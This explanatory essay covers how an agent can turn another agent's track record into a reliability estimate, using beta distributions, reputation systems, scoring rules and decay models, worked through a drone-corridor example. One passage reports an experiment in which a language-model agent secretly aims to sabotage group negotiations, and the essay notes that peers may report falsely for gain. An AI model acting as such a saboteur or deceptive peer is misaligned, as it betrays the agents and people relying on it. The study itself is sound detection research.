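# When an Agent Should Rely on Another Agent's Judgement: Using Track Records to Decide

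## What is an agent deciding when it relies on another?

An agent is any person or system that forms judgements and acts on them. One agent can rely on another by taking its word for a fact, leaving a task to it, or planning around what it is about to do. This saves effort but exposes the relying agent to the other's mistakes. Theories of trust and reliance from computer science, decision theory and philosophy deal with when the saved effort is worth the risk, and how much the other agent's past performance should count in that decision.

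In a simple example, agent A schedules delivery drones and has to know whether a flight corridor is clear or blocked. Before seeing any evidence, A considers both equally likely. A's own analysis is right 75% of the time, whether the corridor is clear or blocked. Agent B, which another company runs, reports on the same corridors, and it was right in 18 of the 20 past cases where someone later verified the facts. Today A's analysis indicates that the corridor is clear, but B reports that it is blocked.

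B is A's peer, which means that A can take B's answers into account but B has no authority over A. That authority belongs to A's operator, the company that runs A and can instruct or stop it. The 18 hits and two misses are B's track record, the stored history of its past answers and their outcomes. The record is evidence of B's reliability, the probability that B is right, or does what it undertook to do, on a given kind of task. A cannot observe this probability and can only estimate it, and the estimate is A's trust in B. If A had no record of its own, it might ask other companies' agents how B had performed for them. An estimate built from such reports is B's reputation. Jøsang (2009) adopts a similar dictionary definition of reputation, as what people generally say or believe about someone's character or standing.

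Unlike all of these, reliance is something A does. A relies on B when it acts on B's judgement without independently establishing that B is right.

### Why trust does not settle reliance

Suppose a dispatcher sends a van over a bridge that floods on one day in ten. That 10% is the dispatcher's prior, the probability held before a piece of evidence comes in. A road-watch service issues a warning on 80% of flood days, and also, wrongly, on 10% of dry days. This morning it issues one. In 1,000 days there are 100 flood days, of which 80 bring a warning, and 900 dry days, of which 90 bring one. So 80 warnings in 170 are true, and the probability of a flood has risen to about 47%. This is the posterior, the probability held once the evidence is in. (A's own analysis does the same work in the drone case: it moves A from 50% to 75% for "clear", before B's report enters.)

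Suppose driving into a flood means a loss of 50, and taking the detour means a loss of 10 whether or not the bridge is flooded. The expected loss of an act is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Without a warning, crossing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the van should cross. After the warning, the expected loss of crossing is about 23.5, so the van should take the detour.

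The dispatcher should act on this warning despite thinking it is more likely false than true. If a flood cost only 15, the expected loss of crossing after a warning would drop to about 7 and the van should cross, even though the dispatcher's opinion of the service would be the same.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to rely is a yes or a no. They add that some damage may be so great that an agent will not risk it, however unlikely the damage or large the possible gain. A plain sum of expected losses has no such limit. Their analysis of excessive trust also gives a practical reason to separate the estimate of another agent from the decision to rely on it. An agent that overrates another needs a better estimate, but an agent that judges the other correctly can still risk too much on a poor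 chance, and more evidence about the other will not correct that.

Treating reliance as a yes-or-no decision is a simplification. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of how people use automated systems, describe reliance this way to keep the discussion tractable, but they note that in practice it is often a matter of degree. The user of a complex system, for example, can engage some of its modes and not others. They are most concerned with misuse, which is relying on automation that does not merit it, and disuse, which is not using good automation.

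Not everyone separates the words in this way. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, take from Castelfranchi the idea that trust already implies a decision to rely on someone. But they also observe that some of the models they review produce degrees of trust with no indication of how an agent should use them. A program that outputs "B: 0.9", for example, has made an estimate about B but has not yet decided whether to rely on B. This is a good reason to use separate words for the estimate and the decision.

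### From Marsh's formula to open systems

Marsh's (1994) doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, greatly influenced the computational study of trust. Marsh wanted a notion of trust simple enough to build into a program. He complained that designers of multi-agent systems assumed their agents were trustworthy. This assumption does little harm in a laboratory, but it fails when agents meet strangers, some of them malicious.

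Marsh split trust into three quantities. Basic trust is an agent's general disposition to trust, based on all its past experience. General trust is how much it trusts one particular agent, and situational trust is how much it trusts that agent in one particular matter. For example, Marsh writes that he would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Each quantity ranges from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Marsh excluded +1 because complete trust would be blind, and an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the other agent at all. Zero does not mean distrust, since the two agents may have just met.

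Two formulas then turn trust into action:

- situational trust = utility × importance × general trust
- cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust)

The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds the threshold. For example, a utility of 0.8, an importance of 0.5 and a general trust of 0.7 give a situational trust of 0.28. With a perceived competence of 0.6 and a risk of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.15, so the agent cooperates. If the risk rises to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.35 and the agent declines, even though its trust in the partner and its view of the partner's competence haven't changed.

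The arithmetic has flaws, several of which Marsh lists himself. Multiplying a negative utility by a negative trust gives positive trust. When distrust is strong enough to make the divisor negative, high risk lowers the threshold instead of raising it. Importance, which Marsh valued as the subjective element in the decision, multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out for any value above zero. It makes a difference only in his variant for urgent jobs, where greater importance lowers the threshold. The structure is better than the arithmetic. It compares an estimate of the other agent with a threshold that depends on what is at risk.

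Castelfranchi and Falcone objected to treating trust as only a subjective probability. Their main opponent was the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They agreed that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but replied that the probability has to be based on something. An anxious father whose daughter is walking home with a schoolmate asks his son what the schoolmate is like, rather than how probable an assault is.

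Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as a set of beliefs. The truster believes that the other agent is able to do the task (competence), intends to do it (willingness), and will not change its mind (persistence). It also has beliefs about the circumstances. To get the degree of trust, they multiply the strengths of the beliefs in opportunity, competence, willingness and persistence. The product of the last two is the strength of the belief that the other agent will actually act. Multiplying requires the beliefs to be independent of one another, which Castelfranchi and Falcone state as an assumption. It will often be false, since an agent that doubts its own ability may well be slower to commit itself.

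Contractors with different strengths can have the same product of ability, willingness and opportunity. If opportunity is certain, a contractor with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.6 comes to 0.54, and so does one with the two figures reversed. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a truster may reasonably choose differently between such cases, because people differ in how they respond to a weak partner and to a hard task. An agent that minimises expected loss on a single job with fixed stakes has no reason to distinguish between them. But the separate figures help the agent decide what to do next. The skilled but reluctant contractor needs an incentive, the keen but unskilled one needs training, and neither remedy will help if the weakness lies in the circumstances. The separate figures also matter when the agent applies its estimate to a new task, since skill at one job may not transfer. Hübner,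 Ben-Naim and colleagues, who build on this account, similarly complain that most models reduce trust and reputation to a number and lose important properties.

Later research moved to open systems, which anyone's agent may join. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes how agents in these systems represent owners with different aims and come and go as they please. A seller can therefore deliver poor goods, leave, and come back under a new name with a clean history. Trust in such a setting is the belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. Marsh's model used only an agent's own dealings with the other party, but an agent can also base this belief on reports from witnesses (third parties with experience of their own) or on what it knows of the other party's motives.

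Ramchurn and colleagues also describe reducing the need for such judgements by designing the rules of interaction so that honesty is in each agent's interest. Security engineering provides further, but limited, protection. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir point out that cryptography can guarantee who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not the quality of its content. A digital signature can prove to A that "blocked" came from B, even if the corridor is clear.

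### What B's record is a record of

B's 18 right answers in 20 measure how often its reports are correct, which depends on both competence and honesty. B's sensors and analysis must correctly find the state of a corridor, and B must then report the answer it reached. Since only the reports were verified, the tally doesn't show whether a wrong report was a mistake or a lie.

Errors of competence and dishonesty deserve separate treatment because the first depend on what makes the question hard to answer, such as fog, a new building or a faulty sensor, while the second depends on what the reporter stands to gain. If B's company wants the corridor to itself this afternoon, B's accurate reports from days when the company had no such interest are weak evidence that today's report is honest.

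Whether B keeps to its announced plans is also separate from whether its judgements are correct. B may fly its drones exactly along the route it published while being wrong about which corridors are blocked, or it may judge corridors very well but revise its routes every few minutes. Keeping to a plan is a form of predictability, which is how well others can foresee an agent's next action, whether or not that action is correct. Castelfranchi and Falcone partly cover predictability with willingness and persistence. The phrase "will do what it says it will", in the definition that Ramchurn and colleagues use, also fits a promised action better than a statement of fact. A therefore needs a separate record of whether B's drones go where B announced, because twenty verified reports about corridors contain no evidence on that.

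### What A can do

On a bare comparison of hit rates, 90% against 75%, B looks like the better source. Twenty cases are few, though, and the usual way of allowing for that is to treat B's reliability as a range of possible values, described by a beta distribution, which narrows as cases accumulate. Even an exact figure would leave A with a choice among several acts:

- Follow B. A treats the corridor as blocked and sends its drones another way.
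- Keep its own answer. A treats the corridor as clear and launches.
- Combine the two. A works out a single probability from both answers, giving each a weight that depends on its source's reliability, and then picks the act with the lowest expected loss.
- Check. A pays for further evidence, by sending a scout drone, say, or by asking B what it saw and when.
- Hand over the decision. A lets B settle the question, perhaps for every corridor of this kind, including cases that A will then never analyse.
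- Change its own plan. A launches ten minutes later or at another height, so that its drones and B's stay out of each other's way.

Combining gives A a probability that the corridor is blocked, whereas following B gives it only the word "blocked" to act on. Either way, A's drones enter the corridor or they don't, but having the probability matters when the losses are unequal. As with the van, a probability well under one half can be enough to justify staying out.

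Checking B's judgement takes time and money, but it reduces reliance in the strict sense, because A acts on that judgement only to the extent that A has not tested it. Handing the decision to B increases reliance. Castelfranchi and Falcone warn that an over-confident agent may delegate so openly that the other agent must make choices and plans it is not equipped to make. A decision about A's flights would also involve weighing A's delivery deadlines against the price of a lost drone, which B's record of reporting whether a corridor was clear does not cover.

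A change of plan addresses a different problem from the other five. Even if each company's schedule is acceptable on its own, their drones can end up in the same stretch of air at once. This is a conflict, meaning that the two agents' actions are incompatible, and A can sometimes remove it without finding out who was right about the corridor. To do that, A needs a good idea of where B's drones will be.

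## How does a track record become an estimate of reliability?

B's 18 right answers out of 20 are compatible with quite different reliabilities. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get 18 or more right out of 20 about one time in five, and an agent that is right 95% of the time will get 18 or fewer about one time in four. It would therefore be rash for A to conclude that B is right 90% of the time. A can instead give each possible reliability a probability and revise those probabilities as cases come in.

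### The beta-binomial update

The method assumes that B's reliability, p, is the same for every report, and that success or failure on one report does not change the chance of success on the next. The probability of a particular sequence of s successes and f failures is then p^s × (1 − p)^f. For 18 successes and two failures, this is about 0.0015 if p is 0.9 and about 0.00035 if p is 0.75. B's record is therefore about four times as probable if p is 0.9 as it is if p is 0.75, which is A's reliability.

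A also needs a prior for p. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat, which makes every reliability equally probable. Raising a shifts the curve towards 1, raising b shifts it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower.

As with the flood warning, A multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence, but now for every possible value of p at once:

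- prior: p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)
- probability of the record: p^s × (1 − p)^f
- product: p^(a+s−1) × (1 − p)^(b+f−1)

The product has the same form as the prior, and rescaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the distribution Beta(a + s, b + f). To update, A therefore only has to add the successes to a and the failures to b. The mean of the new distribution, (a + s) / (a + b + s + f), is also the probability that A should give to B's next report being right. With a flat prior, B's record gives Beta(19, 3), which has a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86.

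This convenience is the main reason for using the beta family. *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, adopts it explicitly for simplicity. Agents' actual reliabilities may not follow a beta distribution.

The estimate is lower than 0.90 because the flat prior has the same effect as two imaginary cases, one success and one failure. The mean is a weighted average of the observed 90% and the prior's 50%, with weights of 20/22 and 2/22. The longer the record, the less the imaginary cases matter:

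| Record | Raw percentage | Mean estimate | Mean after one more mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Ranking peers by raw percentage would put the one with two cases first, whereas the mean estimates put it last. The second and third records have the same percentage, but a single new mistake would lower the estimate by almost 0.04 for the second and by less than 0.005 for the third. If A's own reliability is exactly 75%, the probability that the peer is more reliable than A is about 58% for the shortest record, 93% for B's, and practically 100% for the longest. Even the mean can be the same for records of very different lengths. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) gives the example of one good outcome in two and 100 in 200, which both lead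 to an estimate of 0.5 but deserve very different degrees of confidence.

The update ignores the order of the cases. B's two misses lead to the same Beta(19, 3) whether they happened in its first week or yesterday. This is because the beta model assumes that reliability stays constant. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) shows that it is a special case of a more general model in which reliability can change from one step to the next. To allow for such change, many systems give old cases less weight.

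### The Beta Reputation System and subjective logic

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turned the update into a rating scheme for online markets. At the time, eBay added up the ratings traders gave one another, and Jøsang and Ismail regarded most proposed alternatives as ad hoc. In their scheme, a central service totals each trader's positive feedback (s) and negative feedback (f), adds one to each total, and uses the results as the parameters of a beta distribution. It then rescales the mean to run from −1 to +1 for display, which gives (s − f) / (s + f + 2). B would have a rating of 16/22, or about 0.73, and a trader with no history would have a rating of 0.

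Their example has seven successes and one failure, which gives Beta(8, 2) with a mean of 0.8. They mistakenly describe 0.8 as the most likely value of the trader's future success rate. The most likely value is 7/8, where the curve peaks, and the mean is lower because the curve has a longer tail on the low side. B's curve likewise peaks at 0.90 and has a mean of 0.86. The mean is still the right number for predicting the next case.

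Feedback in this scheme can be part success and part failure, so a half-satisfied buyer can enter 0.5 for each. The service can combine feedback from several traders by adding their totals, as long as it counts each experience only once. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving large transactions more weight, so that many trivial sales cannot dominate a rating. They do not discuss how this weighting affects the curve. A sale with a weight of ten counts as ten observations, so it narrows the curve as much as ten sales would, even though it gives only one chance to see how the seller behaves.

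Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, contains the same information in another form. It represents an estimate as an opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability that the agent would assign without any evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use such opinions to work out how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and they set out the conversion from counts:

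- belief = s / (s + f + W)
- disbelief = f / (s + f + W)
- uncertainty = W / (s + f + W)

W is the weight of the prior, usually 2 for a question with two answers. The 18 successes and two failures then give a belief of 18/22 (0.82), a disbelief of 2/22 (0.09) and an uncertainty of 2/22 (0.09). Disbelief and uncertainty are equal here only because B has two failures and W is 2. To get a single probability, A multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.86 again. As Jøsang notes in *Belief Calculus*, opinions and beta distributions are equivalent, so A can do the same calculations with either.

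The opinion is useful because it separates ignorance from mixed evidence. A peer with no record has an uncertainty of 1. A peer with 100 successes in 200 cases has an uncertainty of about 0.01, with the rest split equally between belief and disbelief. Both have a mean of 0.5, but a few more cases could change the first estimate substantially and would hardly affect the second.

A's choice of the prior weight W can decide whether B looks like a better or worse source than A itself. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) replaces the customary 2 with an adjustable constant and interprets it as a soft threshold, the amount of evidence beyond which an agent begins to have enough confidence to form an opinion. At W = 20, B's 20 cases only just reach that threshold, so the uncertainty is one half and the mean is 28/40, or 0.70, lower than A's own 75%. The paper also excludes opinions with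 zero uncertainty, because they would require an infinite amount of evidence.

Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of cases. Wang, Hang and Singh argue that it should also depend on whether the cases agree. They measure certainty as the area between the posterior curve and the flat line of the uniform prior, counting only the part where the curve is higher. Two successes in two cases give a certainty of about 0.38, while one success and one failure give about 0.19. Jøsang's formula gives an uncertainty of 0.5 for both. The newer measure is closer to the spread of the beta curve, which is wider after mixed results, but an agent has to compute an integral to get it instead of dividing two numbers.

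### Confidence in an estimate

Teacy uses a measure that is easier to interpret. The agent picks a margin of error and calculates the share of the posterior that lies within that margin of the mean. If the margin is 0.1, the share for B is the area under Beta(19, 3) between 0.76 and 0.96, which is about 86%. (It is close to B's mean only by coincidence.) The share is only 34% for two successes in two, and more than 99.9% for 180 in 200.

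In Teacy's worked example, an agent choosing among service providers requires a confidence of at least 0.95 that its estimate of a provider's reliability is within 0.2 of the true value. A provider that succeeded three times out of three has the highest estimate in its group, 0.80, but the confidence is only 0.87, so the agent looks for more evidence before choosing. Another provider succeeded twice out of 17 times, which gives an estimate of 0.16 with a confidence of 0.98, so the agent can be fairly sure that this provider is bad.

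Both the margin and the threshold are arbitrary. At a margin of 0.2, confidence in the estimate for B is about 99% and would pass Teacy's test, but at 0.1 it would fail. The measure is also computed as if the model were correct. If B's reliability changed last month, the posterior can be very narrow and centred on the wrong value.

Confidence in the estimate makes no difference when A must make a single decision now and can learn nothing more first. Teacy shows that when an interaction can only succeed or fail, and each result has a fixed value, the posterior's mean is the only feature of the posterior that affects the interaction's expected value. A should therefore treat a peer at 0.75 based on two cases exactly like a peer at 0.75 based on two thousand. Confidence matters when A can postpone the decision or run a check, or when A expects to deal with the same peer again, because a new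 observation could then change what A does.

Recent designs for language-model agents (large language models that work through a task in steps, often with tools and a memory) keep the whole distribution for a similar reason. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which each agent stores beta distributions for its peers, on the grounds that single-number estimates can be brittle when the evidence is sparse, noisy and changing.

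### What a newcomer starts with

When a peer has no record, the estimate is just the prior. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol under which agents jointly maintain a knowledge base, starts every agent at Beta(1, 1), which gives a newcomer a score of 0.5. Scores affect how much an agent's vote counts, but the protocol also considers the number of past interactions when it sorts agents into tiers, so it can treat a newcomer at 0.5 differently from a long-standing member whose record is half bad.

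A flat prior is a reasonable choice for an agent that knows nothing, but A often knows something. Suppose A has long records for other corridor-reporting agents with similar sensors, and that their reliabilities average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.12. A can choose the beta distribution with that mean and that spread. Its two parameters must add up to

mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1 = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0144 − 1 ≈ 10

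which, divided in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, gives Beta(8, 2). A newcomer of this type starts at 0.8, as if it already had eight successes and two failures. If its first report is wrong, the estimate drops to 8/11, or about 0.73. From a flat prior the same mistake would have left it at 0.33.

The strength of the prior should depend on how similar the agents are in reliability. If their reliabilities had a standard deviation of 0.2, the prior's parameters would add up to only 3, and one early mistake would lower the newcomer's estimated reliability from 0.8 to 0.6. This standard deviation should describe the agents' true reliabilities. Observed percentages vary more, especially in short records, so using their standard deviation makes the prior too weak.

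Teacy's TRAVOS-C model learns this kind of prior. It handles behaviour measured on a continuous scale, such as delivery times. It estimates a little-known agent's behaviour from that of agents that share characteristics with it, relying on them only to the extent that the behaviour of such agents has been correlated. The choice of prior matters less for an agent with a longer history. Starting from Beta(8, 2), B's 18 successes and two failures give a mean of 0.87, compared with 0.86 from the flat prior.

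A generous prior also rewards agents for abandoning a bad record and registering under a new identity. With a flat prior, a peer with two successes in ten has an estimate of 0.25, and registering again would raise it to 0.5. The peer would gain even more if newcomers started at 0.8. A lower starting value weakens this incentive but makes honest newcomers wait longer for their first jobs. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that agents can't change their identities, which the operator of an open system would have to enforce by other means.

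### Counting successes

Someone has to decide what counts as a success before the estimate can be updated. This is easy in the drone case, because someone later looked at the corridor. In a negotiation, a refusal may be sabotage or hard bargaining, and the agents have to judge which it was.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested the Beta Reputation System in such a setting. Five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. Each deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents counted positive observations about the others, such as a compromise that another party confirmed, and negative ones, such as an unexplained change of position. A program then used the counts to update the beta distributions. The paper compared this method with two others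 in which the language model produced the trust score, either from a fixed list of behavioural measures or from criteria it chose.

An assessment counted as a success if an honest agent trusted the saboteur less than every other party. In the main setting, the beta method succeeded in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments. Each of the other methods did better than the beta method with one model and worse with the other. Free judgement, for example, reached about 98% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 75% to 89% with Grok 4.1 Fast. The beta method never came first, but it was the only one that stayed above 89% throughout. It is therefore a sensible default for an operator that does not know which method suits its model.

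The ranking was usually right, but the scores themselves were less informative. Trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, while trust in honest agents rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Anyone who took 0.45 as the probability that the saboteur would cooperate would have been badly wrong. The accuracy of a beta distribution depends on its counts, and the observers in this experiment were slow to record anything negative. They recorded much more good behaviour by honest agents than bad behaviour by the saboteur.

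The agents also lacked a good rule for acting on the trust scores, even though the scores were usable estimates. Without advice on how to use them, agents with scores did not have significantly higher agreement rates than agents with no scores. With explicit guidance, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than with no scores.

### Mistakes that differ in cost

Counting successes and failures gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose A loses a drone, a loss of 50, when B reports a blocked corridor as clear, and takes a detour, a loss of 5, when B reports a clear corridor as blocked. Two peers could each have 18 correct reports and two wrong ones, with one peer's errors both false all-clears and the other's both false alarms. Both would be described by Beta(19, 3), although acting on the first peer's errors would lose A 100 and acting on the second's would lose 10.

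The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta to more than two outcomes. As Liu explains, it has one parameter for each outcome, and the update adds to each parameter the number of times that outcome occurred. A could start with 1 for a correct report and 0.5 for each type of error, which keeps the prior probability of a correct report at one half. For the peer with two false all-clears, the parameters become 19 for correct reports, 2.5 for false all-clears and 0.5 for false alarms, a total of 22. The expected loss from its mistakes is 50 × 2.5/22 + 5 × 0.5/22, or about 5.8 per report. For the peer with two false alarms, it is about 1.7.

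Nunes, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Reputation Assessments*, list the restriction to success or failure as a limitation of Teacy's basic model and point to later work that uses Dirichlet distributions, which allow more than two outcomes. Recording more kinds of outcome leaves fewer of the same 20 cases in each category. How often each error occurs also depends on the mix of cases. If only three of the 20 corridors were blocked, B had only three opportunities to give a false all-clear. If A expects more blocked corridors in winter, it should therefore keep separate tallies for corridors that turned out to be blocked and those that turned out to be clear.

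### Advice in the form of probabilities

Counting hits also loses information when a peer states how sure it is. Reports of "blocked, 60%" and "blocked, 99%" would both count as one success if the corridor was blocked and one failure if it was clear.

A scoring rule gives each stated probability a penalty once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A peer that says a corridor is 90% likely to be blocked scores 0.01 if it is blocked and 0.81 if it is clear. Lower scores are better, and a peer that answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

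Imagine four peers that each name the right answer in nine cases out of ten, but with different stated probabilities for the answers they name:

| Stated probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.10 |
| 90% every time | 0.09 |
| 60% every time | 0.18 |
| 99% in eight cases, all right; 60% in two, one right | 0.05 |

A plain tally gives all four peers the same Beta(10, 2) distribution. The peer in the second row is well calibrated, which means its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The last peer has the best score because it is less confident in the cases where it may be wrong, so A knows when to look more closely.

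The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a peer gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. If it believes that a corridor is blocked with probability t and states q, its expected score is

t × (1 − q)² + (1 − t) × q² = (q − t)² + t × (1 − t)

The second term on the right does not depend on what the peer states, and the first is smallest when q equals t. With a belief of 70%, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50% and 0.30 for an answer of 100%. Many plausible rules do not favour the honest answer. If A used the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome as the penalty, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest answer and only 0.30 for an answer of 100%, so A would teach its peers to exaggerate.

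A still cannot tell from B's good average score how likely B is to be right when it says "90%" today. To estimate this, A can keep a separate beta tally for each level of confidence B states. If B has said "90%" on 12 occasions and was right on nine of them, a flat prior gives Beta(10, 4), and A should treat B's next "90%" as about 71%. Dividing the record this way again leaves few cases in each group.

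The Brier score also penalizes a false all-clear and a false alarm equally when B states them with equal confidence, so A still has to weigh how harmful each error would be when it decides whether to launch. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for a peer that cares about its score. If B's company wants an empty corridor this afternoon more than it wants to avoid a few penalty points, B can still gain by overstating the chance that the corridor is blocked.

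## When does a track record mislead?

When A estimates 0.86 for B, A assumes that B's next report will be the same kind of case as the 20 on file. That assumption is wrong if B has changed since then, if today's corridor is harder than the ones in the record, or if B was accurate only so that A would believe it later, when B could gain by lying. The record itself may also be wrong, if A marked reports as correct when nobody had checked the corridor.

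### Forgetting old cases

If B may have changed, its recent cases should count for more than its old ones. The usual method is exponential forgetting. A picks a factor between 0 and 1 and, whenever a new case comes in, multiplies both tallies by that factor before adding the new result. With a factor of 0.9, the latest case has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Jøsang and Ismail built this into the Beta Reputation System. Each update needs only the two old tallies and the new result, so the system does not have to store the whole sequence.

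If each case weighs 0.9 times as much as the next one, B's 20 cases have a total weight of (1 − 0.9^20) / (1 − 0.9), or about 8.78. If B's two mistakes are its latest cases, they weigh 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the 18 successes weigh 6.88. With a flat prior, the estimate of B's reliability is 7.88/10.78, or about 0.73. If the mistakes are the two oldest cases, they weigh 0.29 together and the estimate is about 0.88. A's own reliability of 75% lies between these estimates, so whether B looks like the better source depends on the order of its cases.

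Forgetting also prevents A from ever becoming very sure of a peer's reliability. The weights add up to at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases, however long the record, so even a peer that has been right a thousand times in a row gets an estimate of 11/12, or 0.92. A peer with a constant reliability of 0.9 gets estimates that average 0.83 and keep fluctuating, typically by about 0.06 in either direction. Without forgetting, 200 cases would bring the average estimate to 0.90 and reduce the typical fluctuation to 0.02.

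A smaller forgetting factor makes the estimate react faster to new results but gives less weight to old ones. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent that succeeds five times and then fails once. Without forgetting, the estimate drops from 0.86 to 0.75. With a factor of 0.5, it drops from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so a single failure cancels out five successes.

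ElSalamouny and colleagues found no good guidance in the literature on choosing the factor. One suggestion is 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of cases over which the other agent's behaviour stays the same, but it comes with no method for estimating m. They therefore calculated how far the estimates would be from the truth for an agent that moves among four states, in which it succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time. They varied the probability that the agent stays in its current state from one case to the next.

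When the probability that the agent would stay in its current state was below one half, it was best to forget almost nothing, giving old results nearly as much weight as new ones. Such an agent changes so often that its latest results are little help in predicting its next state, so its long-run average is the better guide. Forgetting helped when the agent usually stayed in its current state and occasionally left it. For very stable agents, the error depended heavily on the exact forgetting factor, and for an agent that never changed, it was again best not to forget.

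Wang and colleagues adjust the weight given to history instead of using a fixed factor. Their method checks A's earlier estimate against the latest batch of results, as A might check an adviser's predictions. History gets more weight if the estimate matches the results and less if it doesn't. They tested this on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average prediction error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor, 0.82. That is a tiny gain on a large error, and five sellers are a small sample. The practical advantage is that the method doesn't require finding the best fixed factor, which the researchers could identify only after trying every factor on the same data.

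### Good spells and bad spells

Forgetting weights each mistake only by its age and ignores whether mistakes come together, although two in a row may be a sign that something has broken. In *HMM-based Trust Model*, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen use a hidden Markov model to represent changes in an agent's reliability. The agent is always in one of several states, each with its own reliability, and may move to another state between cases with a fixed probability. The observer sees the results and has to infer the state from them. In their example, an agent succeeds 95% of the time in one state and 5% of the time in the other. It leaves the first state with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.12.

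A milder version suits B. Say B is right 95% of the time in its good state and 50% of the time in its bad state, perhaps because a sensor has come loose. B is equally likely to start in either state and has a 5% chance of switching between one case and the next. After a long run of correct reports, the probability that B is in its good state is about 90%. A mistake is ten times as likely in the bad state, so a single mistake lowers that probability to about 48%. A second mistake straight after the first lowers it to 8%. If nine correct reports follow the first mistake instead, the probability rises back to 90%.

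The table shows the probability that B's next report is right, depending on which of the 20 cases were mistakes:

| Mistakes | No forgetting | Factor 0.9 | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases 1 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Cases 10 and 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Cases 19 and 20 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

In the two-state model, the mistake in case 10 has almost no effect on the prediction after case 20, because the correct reports in between make it unlikely that B is still in that bad spell. A mistake in case 19 makes a bad spell much more likely, and the prediction falls to a little above 50%.

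These predictions require A to estimate two reliabilities and two switching probabilities, even with only two states. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen use the Baum-Welch algorithm, which adjusts these numbers step by step to make the observed sequence more probable. It can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and their proof that the approach minimises the expected error applies to sufficiently long sequences. Two mistakes in 20 cases are far too few to estimate the numbers well. A could instead fit the model to long records of similar agents and apply it to B, provided that those agents break down in similar ways.

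### A new version under the same name

Both methods are designed for changes at unknown times. If a company replaces the model behind B and keeps the name, A may know when the change happened. Gradual forgetting is then too slow. With a factor of 0.9, after six reports from the new version, about half the weight in A's estimate still comes from the old one.

A can start a new record and carry over the old one at a reduced weight. At a quarter of its weight, the old record counts as 4.5 successes and half a failure, so the new version starts at 5.5/7, or 0.79. If two of its first four reports are wrong, the estimate drops to 0.68. It would be 0.81 with the old record at full weight and 0.50 without the old record.

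How much weight A should give an earlier version's record depends on how well such records have predicted the performance of later versions. The record deserves more weight if the new version uses the same sensors and most of the same software than if it was built from scratch. Even if the overall hit rate stays the same, the new version may make different mistakes. For example, the old version may have raised false alarms, while the new one could miss obstacles, which would do A much more harm.

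A may never hear about the replacement, so it can ask B's company to put a version number on every report. It can also keep the sensor recordings from verified corridors and occasionally resubmit some of them. If B's answers suddenly differ from its earlier ones, A should treat the old record with caution. These repeat tests take B's time, and they don't measure its accuracy if B has learned the correct answers in the meantime.

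### When the task changes

Even if B hasn't changed, it may be less reliable today because today's question is of a different kind. Suppose 16 of B's 20 corridors were over open ground, and B was right about all 16. The other four ran between tall buildings, and B was right about two. With flat priors, the estimates are 17/18, or 0.94, over open ground and 3/6, or 0.50, between buildings. The overall estimate of 0.86 is too low for corridors over open ground and far too high for those between buildings.

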